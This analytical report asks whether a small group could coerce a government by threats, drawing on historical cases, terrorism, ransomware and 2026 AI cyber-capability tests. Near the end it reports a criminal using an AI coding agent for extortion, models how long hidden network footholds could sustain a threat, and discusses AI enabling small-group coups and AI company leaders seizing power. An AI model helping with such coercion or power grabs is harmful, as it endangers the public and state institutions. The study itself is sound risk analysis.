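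A government can fully believe a threat, suffer some of the threatened harm and still fail to agree on surrender. By 7 August 1945, according to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, most of Japan's cabinet knew that more atomic bombs might fall unless Japan gave in. Yet the ministers remained divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. He had no formal power to overrule them, but they followed him out of deference.

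Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs contributed to Japan's surrender compared with the Soviet attack. Downes and Glaser think it may be impossible to tell which influenced the emperor more, but conclude that the bombs played at least a significant part. This cautious conclusion seems right, because the two events came so close together.

The atomic bomb did not compel Japan to surrender by itself. Japan had been fighting the United States for more than three and a half years and was losing. American forces were preparing to invade. The losses they would suffer gave Japan some hope of better terms, and the bomb offered the United States a way to avoid those losses. After the surrender, Allied troops occupied the country and supervised its government. A small group could achieve the same surprise and perhaps the same destruction, but it could not threaten an invasion or occupy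 the country afterwards.

### What bombing civilians has achieved

Japan was also the target of a long conventional bombing campaign. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns for his book *Bombing to Win* (1996) and found that punishment, or hurting civilians, rarely made a government concede. People under bombing tended to grow angry at the attacker or become apathetic, and they seldom turned on their own leaders. Air power coerced better through denial, which means persuading a government that its military strategy would fail. Pape argued that Japan surrendered for this reason, because the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had wrecked its plan to inflict more casualties on an invasion than the Americans would accept.

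His finding is directly relevant to any group that relies on punishment. Governments have accepted very heavy civilian losses to keep what they were fighting for, as the compliance condition would lead us to expect when giving in would be worse for them than the losses.

But conventional bombing did its damage over months or years, and Pape didn't extend his conclusion to nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite him in support of the rival view that a nuclear-armed state's demands are much more likely to succeed, since few goals short of national survival would be worth suffering a nuclear attack. His evidence therefore gives much more reason to doubt threats from a group that can cause serious but bearable damage than threats from one that could credibly threaten to destroy a country.

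### The years when one country had the bomb

From Hiroshima until the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical example of one state alone holding a decisive new weapon. If threats alone can compel states, one might expect the United States to have used those four years to dictate terms, above all to the Soviet Union.

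The United States made very little use of such threats in the years after 1945. After the threat to Japan, the next nuclear compellent threat on Downes and Glaser's list is the Soviet one over Suez, eleven years later. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list covers compellent threats by nuclear-armed states, whether nuclear or not, and its earliest American entry dates from 1961. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. When it cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, the United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year. Downes and Glaser classify the American nuclear signals in that crisis as deterrence.

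The American atomic monopoly shows that being the only state with a powerful weapon doesn't by itself make other states obey. Stalin's government knew about the bomb and still challenged the United States. But Washington never told Moscow to leave Eastern Europe or face atomic attack, so nobody knows how Moscow would have answered. In the first years the United States had few bombs for a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army was close enough to attack American allies in Western Europe. American leaders also didn't want to start another world war. A group that wanted power badly enough might have fewer scruples, and it might have no allies to protect.

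The bomb may also have won concessions that left no threat in the record, because governments gave way before they were threatened. Downes and Glaser consider this for nuclear weapons in general and think it unlikely. A government would expect a nuclear threat only over something important, and historians would notice if it had given that up without being asked. The government would also do better to wait, since the threat might never come and it could usually still give way if it did. This reasoning is persuasive for large concessions, but it can't rule out smaller acts of caution.

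The monopoly also lasted only four years, because the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb. A country that wanted to use the monopoly to rule others would have had to do so in that time.

### What carries over to a group without an army

Some of this history favours a small group. If it developed its weapon in secret, the government couldn't have taken the weapon into account before the dispute began, and Downes and Glaser's theory suggests that a one-sided advantage matters most in that situation. But like the Soviet Union at Suez, the group would come from outside the dispute, and everything about it would be open to doubt. The British and French dismissed a surprise threat from a superpower whose weapons couldn't reach them, and a group with no record would have to prove much more.

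The group's threat could be easier to believe because the group would have no other way to get what it wants. Downes and Glaser argue that a target doubts a nuclear threat when the challenger could easily achieve its aims with ordinary troops. A challenger with weak conventional forces couldn't do that. The group's stakes might also make its threat more credible. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats lack credibility largely because the challenger's survival is rarely in question. People who have openly threatened to destroy their own government's cities may expect prison or death if they back down, which could make them more willing to carry out the threat.

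However, every challenger in the data was a state with conventional forces, and many could seize what the target refused to give. The shows of force associated with success in Sechser's data usually involved soldiers or ships. A small group would have to demonstrate its weapon instead, and these figures do not show whether that would work as well.

The demands also differed from the one that matters most here, which is that a state let the group rule it. Only 23 of the 210 episodes (11%) included a demand to remove or replace someone in the target's government, and even that usually falls well short of handing over rule. In February 1938, Germany demanded that Austria appoint particular men to key cabinet posts. Austria complied, and German troops marched in the following month. In 1989, Panama refused an American demand to remove Manuel Noriega from power, and the United States invaded.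 In 1994, Haiti's military rulers gave in to an American threat and agreed to let the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, return, and American soldiers landed to make sure he could.

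## How have extortionists, terrorists and other small groups fared against states?

Sechser's count of 210 threats left out terrorists and rebels, although many of them resemble the small group this report considers more closely than any state does. They can't invade, so they hurt people or hold something hostage until a government gives in. Small groups have won a good deal of money this way, and the release of some prisoners, but far fewer policy changes.

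### How often terrorism has worked

Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, compared the stated goals of all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 with what happened. The groups achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%. The Jerusalem Post credits two of these successes to Hezbollah, which drove foreign peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of Lebanon, and the third to the Tamil Tigers, who partly succeeded in winning control of areas of Sri Lanka. Both organisations had thousands of fighters and held territory, so even these aren't examples of a few people compelling a state by threats alone.

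The 7% probably understates what small groups can get. Abrahms left out campaigns that sought only money or prisoners, which are often the easiest demands for a government to meet. Every group on the list was also still active after 2001, so the list couldn't include a movement that had won and stopped fighting, like the one that drove France out of Algeria in 1962. A larger study, *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms 2012), compared 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. About 30% succeeded by a generous standard, under which a government only had to meet one demand in part. Campaigns aimed at civilians did significantly worse than those aimed at military targets.

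Robert Pape found that bombing civilians from the air rarely makes governments concede, but he judged suicide terrorism more effective. He counted eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and linked six of them to significant policy changes by the target state. Abrahms objected that ten of the eleven targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape had counted minor gains as victories. One was Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin in 1997, while it was imprisoning and assassinating Palestinian militants by the hundred. But Pape himself expected suicide campaigns with ambitious goals to gain little more than this, and perhaps to fail completely. He and Abrahms disagree mostly about whether a prisoner's release or a partial withdrawal should count as a success.

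Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter also concluded, from a game-theoretic model and the case of Hamas, that terrorists are surprisingly successful at sabotaging peace talks. A group can do this without anyone agreeing to obey it.

Unlike the evidence above, Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) compares rebels in civil wars who used terrorism with similar rebels who didn't. Those who used terrorism were no better at winning concessions or winning outright, but terrorism did help their organisations survive. That fits the expectation that a group can deter a government more easily than compel it.

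### Whether killing hardens the target

Abrahms explains the poor results of attacks on civilians with a theory from social psychology, which holds that people infer an attacker's goals from the effects of the attack. If a group kills shoppers and commuters, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society, whatever demands it has stated, and sees little point in conceding anything. In the compliance condition, the killing raises p by making the threat more believable, but it also raises a and f by convincing the target that harm or new demands will follow even if it gives in.

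Another possible explanation is that weak or fanatical groups are more likely to attack civilians and would fail anyway. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, confirms that groups with larger goals gain less. But it also reports that Abrahms still found governments less willing to concede after attacks on civilians, even after allowing for the scale of the goals and the fighting strength of both sides. That makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the kind of group that attacks civilians, though these adjustments can't capture everything a government knows about its enemy.

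### Budyonnovsk, 1995

Some hostage-takers have nevertheless won after killing civilians. On 14 June 1995, six months into Russia's war against separatist Chechnya, the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev led more than a hundred fighters into Budyonnovsk, a town in southern Russia, and forced well over a thousand people into its hospital. He threatened to kill them unless Russia stopped the war, withdrew its troops and negotiated with the separatists. His men shot several hostages to show that the threat was real.

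Russian troops stormed the hospital on 17 June but failed to take it, and many hostages died in the fighting. The next day Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin negotiated with Basayev by telephone, with part of the negotiation shown on television. Chernomyrdin agreed to halt military operations in Chechnya, open peace talks and let the gunmen go home. Basayev then freed the hostages and returned to Chechnya. The raid and the failed rescue killed well over a hundred people.

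Basayev's threat worked much as Schelling thought compellence should. The harm had begun and would continue until the government acted, the prime minister could order a ceasefire the same day, and most of the hostages could still be saved. The government had also tried force and failed, during a war that many Russians disliked.

The concession didn't last. The two sides signed a military agreement at the end of July, but it broke down within months, and by then Basayev had no hostages to hold Russia to it. Russian troops left Chechnya only after Chechen fighters recaptured its capital, Grozny, in August 1996, and they returned in 1999. That September, bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people in Russian cities. The government blamed militants from the Caucasus, although who planted the bombs is still disputed. Abrahms tests his theory against the bombings, after which Russians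 who had been ready to let Chechnya go backed a new war to keep it.

Later hostage-takers could not repeat Basayev's success either. When Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002 and demanded a withdrawal, Russian forces pumped in an incapacitating gas and stormed the building. They killed all the militants, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia also made no concessions at Beslan in 2004, where more than 330 people died after militants took over a school. So a government that has conceded to one group may then accept terrible losses rather than concede to the next, perhaps because of the earlier concession.

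### Costa Rica, 2022

The Conti gang, a ransomware group with reported ties to Russia, tried to extort Costa Rica's government without physical violence. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers or steal its data and then demand money. On 17 April 2022 Conti attacked the finance ministry, disabling its tax and customs systems, and it later attacked other agencies. According to Krebs on Security (2022), the gang demanded $10 million and doubled the sum when the government refused. In return it promised not to publish the stolen data, which included citizens' tax returns.

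President Carlos Alvarado of Costa Rica refused within days to pay the Conti ransomware gang. Paganini (2022), in *Conti ransomware claims responsibility for the attack on Costa Rica*, quotes him as saying, "The Costa Rican state will not pay anything to these cybercriminals." His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May, declared a national emergency and also refused. The gang then announced that it meant to overthrow the government by cyberattack and urged Costa Ricans to take to the streets. No uprising followed, and on 20 May Conti leaked more than 670 gigabytes of government data.

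Refusing to pay was expensive for Costa Rica. The country's chamber of foreign trade estimated that the attack cost $125 million in its first 48 hours, more than six times the final demand, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a cyber law database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre. A second gang, Hive, hit the social security fund on 31 May and reportedly asked for $5 million to restore its systems. Health officials lost access to medical records, and teachers went without pay. The disruption lasted until the end of June.

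Costa Rica had good reason to refuse Conti's $20 million demand, even though the attack cost the country $125 million. Most of that loss had already happened, and Conti was mainly offering not to publish the stolen files. The government couldn't have checked whether the gang deleted them, and paying would have shown others that it could be extorted. Refusing also brought help with the recovery from Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain. The United States offered a $10 million reward for information on Conti's leaders, and the gang broke up within months. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, but it could still refuse a group that had shut down much of its administration, because Conti had no way to govern in its place.

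### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, looked far more like the imagined group with a secret weapon. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had thousands of followers and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He recruited science graduates, who made the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against the sect, and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

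Abrahms's sample includes Aum among the failures, and the sect won no political concession. But Aum is a poor test of compellence, because it never made a demand of the government backed by the threat of a gas attack, and it denied responsibility. The subway attack seems to have been an attempt to disrupt a police raid that the sect's leaders expected, which is brute force in self-defence. It failed, and about 2,500 police officers raided Aum's premises two days later. They arrested Asahara in May, a court dissolved the sect as a religious corporation, and in 2018 Japan hanged him and twelve of his followers.

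Aum's silence is still relevant to whether a small group could compel a state by threats alone. The sect had the most frightening weapon in this history, but it could not use it as a threat because it depended on the police not knowing what it had, and they would have known where to look if it had made a public demand.

Eighteen years earlier, five hijackers with ordinary weapons had got much more out of the same state. In September 1977, members of the Japanese Red Army, a small left-wing militant group, hijacked a Japan Airlines flight and forced it to land in Dhaka. They demanded $6 million and the release of nine prisoners. Japan paid and freed the six prisoners who were willing to go, and the hijackers released everyone on board in stages. The government had specific demands that it could meet within days, and it would get the hostages back in return.

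### Nuclear extortion in the United States

Americans have been threatening to set off nuclear bombs for money since at least 1970, when a 14-year-old boy demanded $1 million and safe passage out of the country in return for not destroying Orlando, Florida. Before the police caught him, officials had been unable to rule out that the weapon in his sketch was real. In 1974 someone demanded $200,000 to spare Boston. Nothing came of the threat, but the government responded by setting up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of scientists, to assess such threats and look for bombs. Over the following decades the team evaluated more than a hundred threats and never found a bomb behind any of them.

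One extortionist did have nuclear material. In 1979 a temporary worker at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a nuclear explosion. He sent the plant's manager a sample and demanded $100,000, threatening to scatter the rest in an American city. The sample made his threat credible, but it also led the FBI to look among people with access to the plant. Agents soon arrested him, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

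Because none of these people had a bomb, these cases are not evidence of how the United States would respond to someone who did. The government first reacted by trying to find out whether the threat was real while searching for the person who made it. An extortionist who wants money has to arrange to collect it, which gives investigators a lead.

### What victims of ransomware will pay for

Ransomware gangs threaten thousands of organisations a year, so their success rate can be measured. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports figures from Coveware, a firm that handles such cases for victims. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's clients paid, the lowest share it had recorded. The average was about 77% in 2019 and 24% in 2025. In the third quarter, the latest available, fewer than one in four paid, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep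 multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026).

Coveware's clients aren't a representative sample, and other counts are quite different. The security firm S-RM found that 24% of the victims it dealt with in 2025 paid, up from 14% the year before, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* (2026). Sophos (2026), another security company, looked only at victims whose data the attackers had encrypted and found that 48% paid. Among local and state governments, 72% paid, the highest share of any sector.

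Judging by the Sophos figure for governments, local authorities often give in to small groups. But they paid to get their systems working again and did not change their laws or leaders. Some authorities refuse to pay. In 2026 the state government of Berlin turned down a demand for 30 bitcoin from the Rhysida gang, and the gang published about 5.8 terabytes of the government's data.

Victims seem more willing to pay for something they can check. An organisation that buys a decryption key can try it at once, while one that pays a gang to delete stolen files has only the gang's word. Only 15% of Coveware's clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid in the second quarter of 2026. They had reason to be suspicious, since police who raided the LockBit gang in 2024 found data that victims had paid it to delete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026)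 reports that MIP Holdings, a South African technology company, paid a gang called The Gentlemen, which then started extorting the company's clients.

Jun (2021), in *The Political Economy of Ransomware*, argues that encryption works better than bombing for taking hostages because it can be undone. Bombing permanently destroys its targets, so the longer it lasts, the less the victim can save by conceding. Encryption keeps costing the victim money at no further cost to the attacker, and the victim can still get everything back by conceding. Jun thinks states might use encryption to win small political concessions, such as an ally's withdrawal from American sanctions, but doubts that it could force a state to surrender unconditionally. Whether cyberattacks are technically capable of supporting larger threats is a separate question.

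Smaller demands also seem to succeed more often. In cases where the victim's decision became public, the median demand was $250,000 when the victim paid and $700,000 when it refused, according to DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). But gangs ask for more from larger organisations, which may have better backups and lawyers, so the size of the demand may not be why they refused.

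AI has already increased the number of people one extortionist can threaten. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers and emergency services. The agent did much of the work of breaking into networks, sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to set the ransoms and drafted a note to each victim. The ransoms ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, usually due within two or three days. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and did not report that anyone had paid. In July 2026 researchers identified a campaign called JadePuffer, which they believe was the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI.

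Both reports concern the scale and skill of attacks. The criminal in Anthropic's case threatened to publish data, and Coveware's clients now refuse such demands about 85% of the time. One person could do the work of a team, but each victim still had to decide whether to pay and had the same reasons to doubt a promise not to publish.

### Would a stronger weapon have changed the results?

Some of these failures were clearly due to weak weapons. The nuclear extortionists had no bombs, Aum's attacks killed far fewer people than its leaders intended, and most terrorist groups can inflict only a small part of the harm that governments endure in war. If AI gave a group the means to do much more harm, governments might accept demands that they now dismiss. Nobody in this record could credibly threaten to destroy a country, so the record doesn't show how a government would respond to such a threat.

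Groups with stronger weapons haven't consistently gained more. Five hijackers got money and prisoners from Japan, and Basayev's gunmen at Budyonnovsk got a ceasefire from a nuclear power, while Conti disrupted a whole national administration and got nothing. The hijackers and Basayev wanted things that a government could deliver in days, and they held hostages they could release. A handful of famous cases can't prove that this made the difference, but research on terrorism has also found that groups with larger goals gain less. There is less evidence on whether reversible harm wins concessions, and most of it comes from ransomware. Budyonnovsk suggests that a government may make concessions even after a group has killed people, if many more can still be saved. When an attack leaves nobody to save, the government has nothing to bargain for and a reason to take revenge.

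A stronger weapon might help protect a group from the police, who ruined several of these groups. Officers might hesitate to raid a building if they thought the people inside could kill a city's population. The weapon would help less with the problem Basayev faced after Budyonnovsk, when he had to release his hostages to complete the bargain and so lost his hold over Russia. A group with a lasting weapon could keep it and repeat the threat whenever the government broke its word. But the government would then have less reason to concede, because no concession could end the danger.

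## Can cyber weapons support a compellent threat?

A group that wants to repeat its threats needs a weapon that still works after the target knows about it. Many cyber weapons fail this test because they depend on flaws that the target would fix if it found them. In other ways they seem well suited to compellence. A few people can use them from a distance, the harm can begin small and grow, and the attacker can sometimes undo it. Scholars have mostly doubted that cyber weapons could compel a state, and the record of cyber operations between states supports that doubt. But most of that record dates from before AI systems could break into networks by themselves.

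### Why a cyber threat wears out

The most valuable software flaws are zero-days, which the people who could fix them don't yet know about. Once those people learn of a flaw, they can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it from attacks through that flaw. A group that shows a government exactly how it would attack therefore also shows it what to repair, whereas a state can parade a missile without making it less dangerous. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) note in *Invisible Digital Front* that malicious code quickly loses its destructive value after its first use, so attacks tend to do the most damage when the target least expects them.

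A compellent threat works only if the target expects the harm and gives in to avoid it. The target can easily dismiss "We can turn off your hospitals" as a bluff, but a threat that names the hospitals sends engineers to look for the intruder. A state can't announce an attack beforehand without endangering the access it needs to carry it out, which *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) lists among the main obstacles to cyber coercion. In the compliance condition, the details that raise p, the probability the target assigns to the threat, also lower H, the harm the group can still do.

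Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, shows how much a cyber weapon can depend on secrecy. It damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme while the programme's engineers looked for other causes. Its makers demanded nothing, so Stuxnet was an act of brute force rather than compellence.

Cyberattacks also have uncertain effects, because an attacker rarely knows how a target's systems will fail or how good its backups are. And the damage is often temporary. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine for several hours, in the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. *Small and Unthreatening* (Johansmeyer, 2026) found that the financial damage from incidents including WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malicious code that spread around the world in 2017, was more limited and reversible than people had feared.

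Reversible harm is useful to the threatener when the victim cannot reverse it alone. Jun argues that encryption suits extortion, but this holds only if the victim needs the attacker's key. A victim that can restore its systems from backups has no need to concede, and the attacker has used up its access without gaining anything.

Anonymity protects attackers from retaliation, but it also makes compelling a target harder. Kostyuk and Zhukov point out that a target unsure who attacked it will also be unsure what would prevent the next attack. Ransomware gangs solve this problem by using a pseudonym and proving that they hold the victim's data, which is enough to collect a payment. A group that wanted to govern would have to say who should receive power, and the police would then know whom to look for.

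### How rarely cyber operations have won concessions

In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen (2019) used a database they had built with Ryan Maness to count 272 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11, or 4%, appeared to produce even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the attacking state had also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Most of the 11 belonged to long American counter-espionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia.

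The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a later version of the database, which runs to 2020 and contains 433 incidents. The concession rate is 2.8%, down from 4.5% for the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both rates equal about 12 concessions, so the 167 extra incidents seem to have added almost none.

Some of these failures weren't attempts to coerce. More than half of the 272 operations were espionage, and spies usually hope the victim won't notice. The overall success rate therefore isn't comparable with the 41.4% in Sechser's study of military threats, which included only explicit demands. But even if all 11 concessions came from the 124 operations that disrupted or damaged something, the success rate for those operations would be just under 9%.

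The more serious limitation is that the database contains nothing close to what a group with a decisive weapon would threaten. The compilers rate severity from one to ten, where ten means the attack directly caused mass deaths, and no incident scores above six. They also leave out criminals and other non-state attackers. Their figures are good evidence that ordinary cyber operations seldom change a rival state's behavior, but they provide little evidence about how a state would respond to a credible threat to shut down its power and water.

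Kostyuk and Zhukov looked for a more immediate effect, on fighting during a war. They collected 1,841 cyber attacks in Ukraine between 2013 and early 2016, most of them low-level, and compared their timing with that of 26,289 military operations by government and pro-rebel forces. Violence by one side did not fall shortly after a burst of cyber attacks by the other, as it should have if the attacks had compelled anyone. Hackers on each side had trouble even responding to events on the battlefield. Kostyuk and Zhukov found much the same in Syria, using 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence. They say this could change, and compare the hackers to the air forces of the First World War, which flew reconnaissance long before they could affect the course of a battle.

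Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some analysts quoted by Lonergan and Poznansky predicted that destructive cyberattacks might push Kyiv into concessions or break Ukraine's will to fight. Ukraine kept fighting through cyberattacks and then years of missile attacks.

Lonergan and Poznansky also argue that it is unfair to single out cyber weapons for failing to coerce, since sanctions and bombing usually fail too. Leaders often choose a cyber operation because they are unwilling to take stronger action, and a target that realises this has less reason to give in. This weakness might not apply to a small group, which would have no stronger option to hold back.

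### The attack on Sony

The clearest success of cyber compellence was against a company. In November 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, disabled much of its network and began publishing unreleased films, employees' personal data and executives' emails. They demanded that Sony withdraw *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea, which denied it.

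On 16 December the hackers threatened violence against cinemas that showed the film. The large American cinema chains dropped it, and the next day Sony cancelled its Christmas release. President Obama publicly called the cancellation a mistake. Within days Sony released the film after all, online and in a few hundred independent cinemas. About two million people watched it online over the holiday.

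The Sony case gives some support to the view that cyber coercion can work without physical destruction if it harms the target enough and divides its leaders. The leaked emails embarrassed Sony's executives and set them arguing during the crisis, and Amy Pascal, the studio's co-chair, lost her position in February 2015. The hackers could also keep up the pressure, because no patch could take back the files they had copied. Stolen secrets are thus an exception to the rule that cyber weapons lose their effectiveness, at least until the thief publishes them.

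But Sony gave way only briefly and in part, over a single film. The cancellation followed a threat of physical attacks on cinemas, so the hack was probably not the only cause. A government under the same pressure would have had more means of resisting. Sony relied on cinema chains, which were worried about their own customers, and when it wanted to defy the hackers, it had the encouragement of the US president, whose country North Korea was in no position to punish. If a state with a large hacking force could win only this limited concession from a film studio, the case is weak evidence that a few people could make a cabinet resign.

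### What AI changed in 2026

Two assumptions in the older research now look weaker: that zero-days are scarce, and that a serious attack needs months of work by rare specialists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their hacking ability on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

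AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The Cooling Tower result matters more for threats against a country because industrial control systems run machinery in factories and power plants.

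These networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. Independent evidence came on 1 December from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a much harder cyber range with stronger security and no planted route in. AISI had spent five months on the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that it completed, while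 the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

Price is hardly an obstacle any more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A hundred such runs would cost less than $17,000. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses and test them by experiment, which none had done on its earlier ranges. It describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

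The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. A setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

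Real attacks have so far been cruder. The NCSC has recorded several break-ins since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools. It found that these attacks exploited old, simple weaknesses very fast rather than new flaws, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, for days. The Canadian government and the European Commission have also suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Losing some online services for a few days does far less harm than it would take to make a government surrender.

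### Holding many systems at risk at once

Finding software flaws, even a thousand of them, is not enough to support a compellent threat. The group needs access to vital systems that would let it do serious damage, and it must keep enough of that access, undetected, while a government debates its demand. AISI's tests measure how well a model can break into one network, but not how long it could stay in many networks.

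An example with invented numbers shows why time matters. Suppose the group has 100 footholds, meaning hidden access to 100 vital systems, each enough to cause serious damage. Closing one foothold doesn't help defenders close another. Defenders close a fixed share of the remaining footholds every week through patching and routine maintenance. The government will consider giving in only while the group holds at least 50. The group begins by using up ten footholds to prove that its threat is real, leaving it with 90.

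| Share lost each week | Left after 4 weeks | Left after 12 weeks | Time until fewer than 50 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83 | 71 | 29 weeks |
| 10% | 59 | 25 | 5.6 weeks |
| 30% | 22 | 1 | 1.6 weeks |

At a loss of 10% a week, the demonstration sets the group back only as much as one week of patching does. It hurts the group more by prompting a search. If the government puts every available engineer on the problem and the weekly loss rises from 10% to 30%, the group has less than twelve days to get what it wants, instead of more than five weeks.

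Suppose instead that the group follows Schelling's advice and keeps up steady pressure until the target gives in, using five footholds every week with no large demonstration at the start. Even if the weekly loss stays at 10%, the group has fewer than 50 footholds within four weeks and runs out during the eleventh, because keeping up the pressure uses up the footholds it needs to continue.

The group can last longer if it keeps finding new footholds, and here AI could make a real difference. In the long run its stock settles at

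(new footholds per week − footholds used per week) ÷ share lost per week

A group that gains 15 footholds a week, uses five and loses 10% of its stock to repairs can maintain 100 indefinitely. It could then sustain its threat even as individual flaws were fixed, which would overturn the old argument that cyber threats wear out. If defenders raise the weekly loss to 30%, the same effort supports only 33 footholds. If AI doubles both the group's net gain and the defenders' rate of repair, the stock stays the same. The outcome therefore depends on which side AI speeds up more, and nobody has measured that for a real country.

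Loss rates probably differ widely between systems. Haigh advises finding and fixing vulnerabilities within hours, and a ministry that managed this would give an intruder little time. But ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes older operational systems, in sectors such as energy, that are difficult to patch or can't run modern security controls. The top row of the table may be more accurate for these systems, whose failure a government would also fear most. A government that knew of the threat could disconnect some of them and run them by hand, which would be expensive and inconvenient but perhaps preferable to complying.

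Assuming that footholds are independent also favours the group. Many organisations run the same software, so a group might hold all 100 systems through a single flaw. If that flaw has a 10% chance of discovery each week, the group has about a 66% chance of still holding everything after four weeks and a 34% chance of holding nothing. With 100 independent footholds, each facing the same weekly risk, it would almost certainly still have more than 50. The group may not know how many it has left, because defenders who discover an intruder sometimes watch quietly before they act.

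Even a large stock of cyber weapons doesn't solve the problem of assurance. A government can't verify that the group has given up access the government never knew about, so it has to assume that the group will keep some after it complies. In the compliance condition, the group's ability to hide raises both a, the chance of harm despite compliance, and f, the expected loss from later demands.

### Smaller conspiracies and better-prepared defenders

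After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some writers on AI governance argued that it had reduced the number of people needed for a coup. Until recently, hacking a military's autonomous systems, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, would have required a team of experts, any of whom might refuse or warn the authorities. If a model can do most of the experts' work, a handful of plotters could disrupt the systems that loyal forces depend on just when they need those forces to hesitate.

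The usual reply is that defenders get the same tools first. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. Its partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The reply has a sound basis, because finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it. Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* makes the same point about human hackers, whose skills are useful for both attack and defence. In the worked example, a defensive head start reduces the number of footholds available at the start and increases the share that the group loses each week.

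A head start helps only those who get it and act on it. If a partner publishes a patch, a water company may not install it. Anthropic warned that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months.

Glasswing protects much better against outsiders than against the people who run it. Forethought considered the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to seize power, and under Glasswing the leaders of one company decide who may use the model and whose systems get attention first. They could keep a stronger model for themselves while their partners were still making repairs with the older one. The partners reduce this danger somewhat, because dozens of experts outside the company learn roughly what its models can do and would be harder to surprise than a government that had heard nothing.

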